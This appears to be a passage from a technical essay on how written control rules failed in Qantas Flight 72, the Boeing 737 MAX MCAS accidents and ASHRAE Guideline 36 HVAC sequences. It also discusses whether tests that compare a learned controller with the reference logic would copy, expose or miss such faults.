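On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The first drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the accident to a faulty data unit and a rule for filtering its readings.

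The readings concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too high, the aircraft stalls. The A330 has one sensor for it on the left side of the fuselage and two close together on the right. Using the median of three readings is the usual way to exclude a bad one, but in a sideslip both right-hand sensors can be wrong together, and the median would then exclude the correct left one. The flight computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, under these rules:

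- Normally the value follows the average, with a limit on how fast it may change.
- If sensor 1 or 2 strays too far from the median of all three, the computers hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a reading stays too far from the median for more than a second, they reject its source for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds are over, they accept the current average once, without the rate limit and without comparing it with the median.

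The last rule contains the flaw. The values in the table are those Airbus used to reproduce the first pitch-down in a simulator, except for the size and length of the first spike, which are illustrative.

| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 0.5 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
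| 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

At 26 degrees, two automatic protections together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sticks had no effect. The computers would have ignored the second spike if it had ended before the 1.2 seconds were up or begun just after. They ignored almost all of the many spikes on that flight.

Airbus introduced the flaw while correcting an earlier one. The original algorithm came from the A320, and a test flight in December 1991 showed that it could reject a correct left-hand sensor, so Airbus redesigned it and added the 1.2-second hold. Engineers wrote the requirements in a formal graphical language, reviewed and simulated them, and produced a safety assessment of more than 2,000 pages. The assessment listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it identified was a simultaneous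 failure of two data units, with an estimated probability below Airbus's target of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

One event in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$, or 36 times the target. The calculation covered only the route the engineers had thought of. ATSB notes that this rate still meets the certification guidance, which allows up to $10^{-7}$ for an effect of this severity. But an estimate from a single event is very uncertain, and at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

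Redundant software didn't help either. Each flight computer had two channels, programmed by different teams from the same specification, so both contained the flaw. The channels' outputs differed briefly, only because they read the sensors at slightly different moments. That difference caused the first computer to stop controlling the elevators after the pitch-down had begun, but the computers that took over ran the same algorithm, and the second pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. This is an example of the oracle problem, since a backup built from the same specification protects against a broken computer but not against an error in that specification.

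The ATSB doubts that automated safety analysis would have found the flaw, because those techniques start from known equipment failures. The kind of model checking used for PLC programs doesn't need to know the failures in advance, since it lets inputs take any value. A checker could in principle have let sensor 1 vary freely and returned the two spikes as a counterexample to the property "one faulty sensor never moves the value used by more than a few degrees". The computers checked the sensors every 40 milliseconds, so the 1.2 seconds between the spikes spanned 30 readings, and a search limited to 20 would have missed them. Somebody would also have had to write that property, and Airbus's requirement referred only to a runaway, a reading that drifts steadily away.

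ATSB (2011) lists the corrections. Within eight days, Airbus told crews how to switch off a data unit that showed these symptoms. A new algorithm dropped the 1.2-second hold and rejected sources whose readings oscillated. All of Qantas's A330s had it by November 2009.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and several assumptions

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing countered this partly with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which turns the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to bring the nose down. Two reports describe how MCAS worked: *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

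MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack exceeded a speed-dependent threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but it started again five seconds later if the angle reading was still high. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only the one that fed the flight control computer in charge, which alternated between the left and right computers from flight to flight.

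Boeing also weakened an existing safeguard. On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally cuts off any automatic nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one from the start of a flight out of Jakarta. Investigators found that it had been miscalibrated during maintenance, according to the German broadcaster DW. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the sensors of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

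Boeing's safety assessment had considered MCAS acting by mistake and rated it "major", two grades below "catastrophic". As NTSB explains, the rating relied on assumptions that FAA guidance allowed:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots immediately relieve heavy control forces by re-trimming.
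- Trained crews follow the procedure they have memorised.

KNKT adds that the five-second restart was based on the assumption that pilots would return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. If each MCAS input moved the stabilizer two units nose-down and the pilots reversed only one and a half, the aircraft would be two units out of trim after four rounds, and the pilots would have to pull steadily to stay level.

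Boeing tested the rating in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would and observing the pilots, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that triggered MCAS in the accidents. In those flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to recognize a trim problem amid these warnings. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the guidance assumed a response within three seconds and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

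Nine days after the first accident, the FAA ordered an expanded version of the existing procedure, which tells pilots to cut power to the trim motor and leave it off. In the second accident, the Ethiopian crew apparently cut the power, but the aircraft was already out of trim. The flight data suggest that they later restored it, and MCAS acted again. Regulators then grounded the fleet. The software that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and cannot command more nose-down trim than the pilots can counter with the column.

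The aircraft's software also failed to meet one of Boeing's requirements, which called for an alert on every 737 MAX when the two angle-of-attack readings differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. The delivered software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20 percent of airlines had chosen, and Lion Air was not among them. Boeing noticed the mismatch in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for 2020. A single scripted conformance test, with mismatched sensors and no optional display, would have revealed the defect. But software that passed the test would still have contained the same MCAS, and the pilots' procedure for the alert did not call for any action.

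### Ambiguities and corrections in Guideline 36

HVAC faults seldom hurt anyone, so nobody investigates them this closely. The best-known figure is that about a third of control errors in large HVAC systems are programming errors. Wetter and colleagues take it from a paper that Barwig, House and colleagues presented in 2002 at a conference of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy. The figure predates Guideline 36 and counts programming errors regardless of how well the control sequence was written, though some of them probably began as misreadings of the sequence.

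The plant-staging fault in the CDL library began when the programmers merged two events into one standing condition. The documentation has one rule for staging commands ("Any unavailable stage is skipped during staging events") and another for a stage that becomes unavailable while it is running. The merged condition gives a different result from the documented rules when the plant is in stage 1, stage 2 is unavailable and a command to step up arrives.

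| | Read as events ("when") | Read as a condition ("if") |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | On a command, go to the next available stage | Whenever the present stage is unavailable, go to the next |
| Path | 1 → 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 |
| Start-up procedure of stage 2 | Never begins | Begins, although the stage lasts zero seconds |

A log that records the stage once a minute shows the same jump from 1 to 3 in both cases. An engineer who compared only the stage numbers would conclude that the two programs agree.

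In another case, the guideline itself was wrong. Before the 2024 correction, its logic could generate requests below the 95 percent threshold. If three zones in a 20-zone building send false requests for colder supply air and the rule ignores two requests, the third makes trim and respond lower the supply-air temperature by 0.2°C at each step, when it should raise it by 0.1°C. With a step every two minutes, the supply air cools from 18 to 12°C within an hour, although no room needs it colder. Under the corrected rule, a request can start only above 95 percent, so the temperature would rise.

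ASHRAE also corrected the published text, not just an implementation of it, when it changed from trimming at every step to trimming *or* responding and set a new default for ignored requests in large buildings.

The translators also made errors. Wetter and colleagues concluded in 2018 that nobody can verify an implementation of these sequences by inspection, because they contain too many timers, switches and interlocks. One error found in their whole-building simulations was a division by zero, which the simulation software at first worked around. The researchers recommended writing Guideline 36 in CDL. That would remove doubts such as whether "when" or "if" is meant, but a rule written precisely in a formal language can still be wrong, as one of Airbus's was.

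### Which faults a check would copy, expose or miss

These faults fall into a few kinds, and comparing a learned controller's outputs with the reference handles none of them well. In the table, a check "copies" a fault if the learned controller must reproduce the fault to pass.

| Kind of fault | Example | Comparing outputs | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | The staging clause | Copies the programmer's reading | A second program, written independently from the same text |
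| Missing condition | Qantas 72 | Misses it in ordinary tests, copies it if the tests include the condition | A property about the result, checked for all inputs |
| Wrong assumption about sensors or people | MCAS | The same | Tests with failed sensors, every resulting alert and real pilots |
| Wrong aim | A fixed supply-air temperature | Copies it | Comparing results, if somebody measures the right one |

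Suppose an engineer tests a learned replacement for MCAS against the original on recorded flights. Hardly any of those flights contain a failed sensor, so the test passes both a network that would repeatedly push the nose down on a false reading and one that would ignore the reading. If the engineer adds a false reading to the test, the dangerous network still passes because it matches MCAS, and the better one fails.

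Properties help expose a faulty rule only if they come from analyzing hazards rather than from the rule's text. "If the angle of attack exceeds the threshold, the stabilizer moves nose-down" is a fair extract from the MCAS rule, but a controller must reproduce the fault to satisfy it. Analyzing the hazards instead gives "One failed sensor must never cause repeated nose-down trim", which MCAS violates. Likewise, a property copied from the old HVAC text would have allowed the false requests. An engineer who takes properties from a published sequence therefore needs to work out what each rule is meant to prevent and write that down, even where the text doesn't say.

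Checking software alone cannot test assumptions about people. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers reconsider their assumptions about pilots, taking into account all the alerts that a failure can produce. The same applies to the assumption that a building operator will notice when a learned controller goes wrong.

The older ASHRAE sequence that Wetter and colleagues simulated is a mild example of control logic with the wrong aim. It held the supply-air temperature constant during working hours. A program can do this without error and still waste energy. Neither accident report gives a clear example of a wrong aim.

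### What a written rule makes possible

Engineers can find and repair a fault in a written rule, which weakens the argument that such faults favor learned controllers. The ATSB identified the exact step that failed on Flight 72. On 27 December 2008, less than three months later, the same kind of data fault occurred on another Qantas A330. Its crew had the new procedure and switched off the faulty source after 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a pitch-down. The corrected algorithm later went to the other A330s and A340s.

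A neural network has no such step to correct. Its makers can retrain it and send the new version to every user, but they cannot easily show that the fault is gone or that the rest of its behaviour is unchanged. If each building has its own adapted network, somebody has to retrain and check each one.

Publication adds to this advantage because anyone can read Guideline 36 and report an error, whereas outsiders learned how the Airbus and Boeing rules worked mainly from the investigations. But correcting the text does not reprogram controllers already installed, and the CDL library still contains the older form of trim and respond. The first correction for the 737 MAX reached pilots within days but did not prevent the second accident. The Qantas flaw was introduced by a correction to the logic, so a revised rule needs new tests as much as a retrained network does.

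### Selection bias in accident reports

Accident reports cover events that harmed someone, and events without harm leave much thinner records. The data unit from Flight 72 had already produced spikes for about 30 minutes on a flight in September 2006. The spikes had no reported effect on the flight path, and nobody saw a reason to investigate in detail. Manufacturers of such units generally learn the details of a fault only when an airline removes the unit and sends it in.

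Lion Air had a similar warning. On the flight before the accident, another crew encountered the same MCAS fault in the same aircraft, cut power to the trim motor and flew on to Jakarta. The captain reported the speed and altitude alerts in the maintenance log, but not the stick shaker or the trim problem. If that had been the aircraft's only flight with the fault, the flaw in MCAS might have stayed unknown for longer.

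Successes are even harder to count, because stall protection that works produces no accident and usually no report. The published cases can therefore show how codified logic fails, but not whether it fails more often than a learned controller would. Learned controllers appear in few accident reports, partly because few have run for long where a failure could hurt someone. By comparison, the A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours at the time of the Flight 72 count.

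Reports also attribute accidents to many causes. The KNKT listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air accident, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), so treating it only as a failure of codified logic would overstate the role of MCAS. The ATSB advised that service records for safety-critical units should include every reported problem, even those that don't lead to a unit's removal, to make rare faults easier to find. For a learned controller, the equivalent record would include each monitor intervention and operator override, with the sensor readings from the minutes before it.
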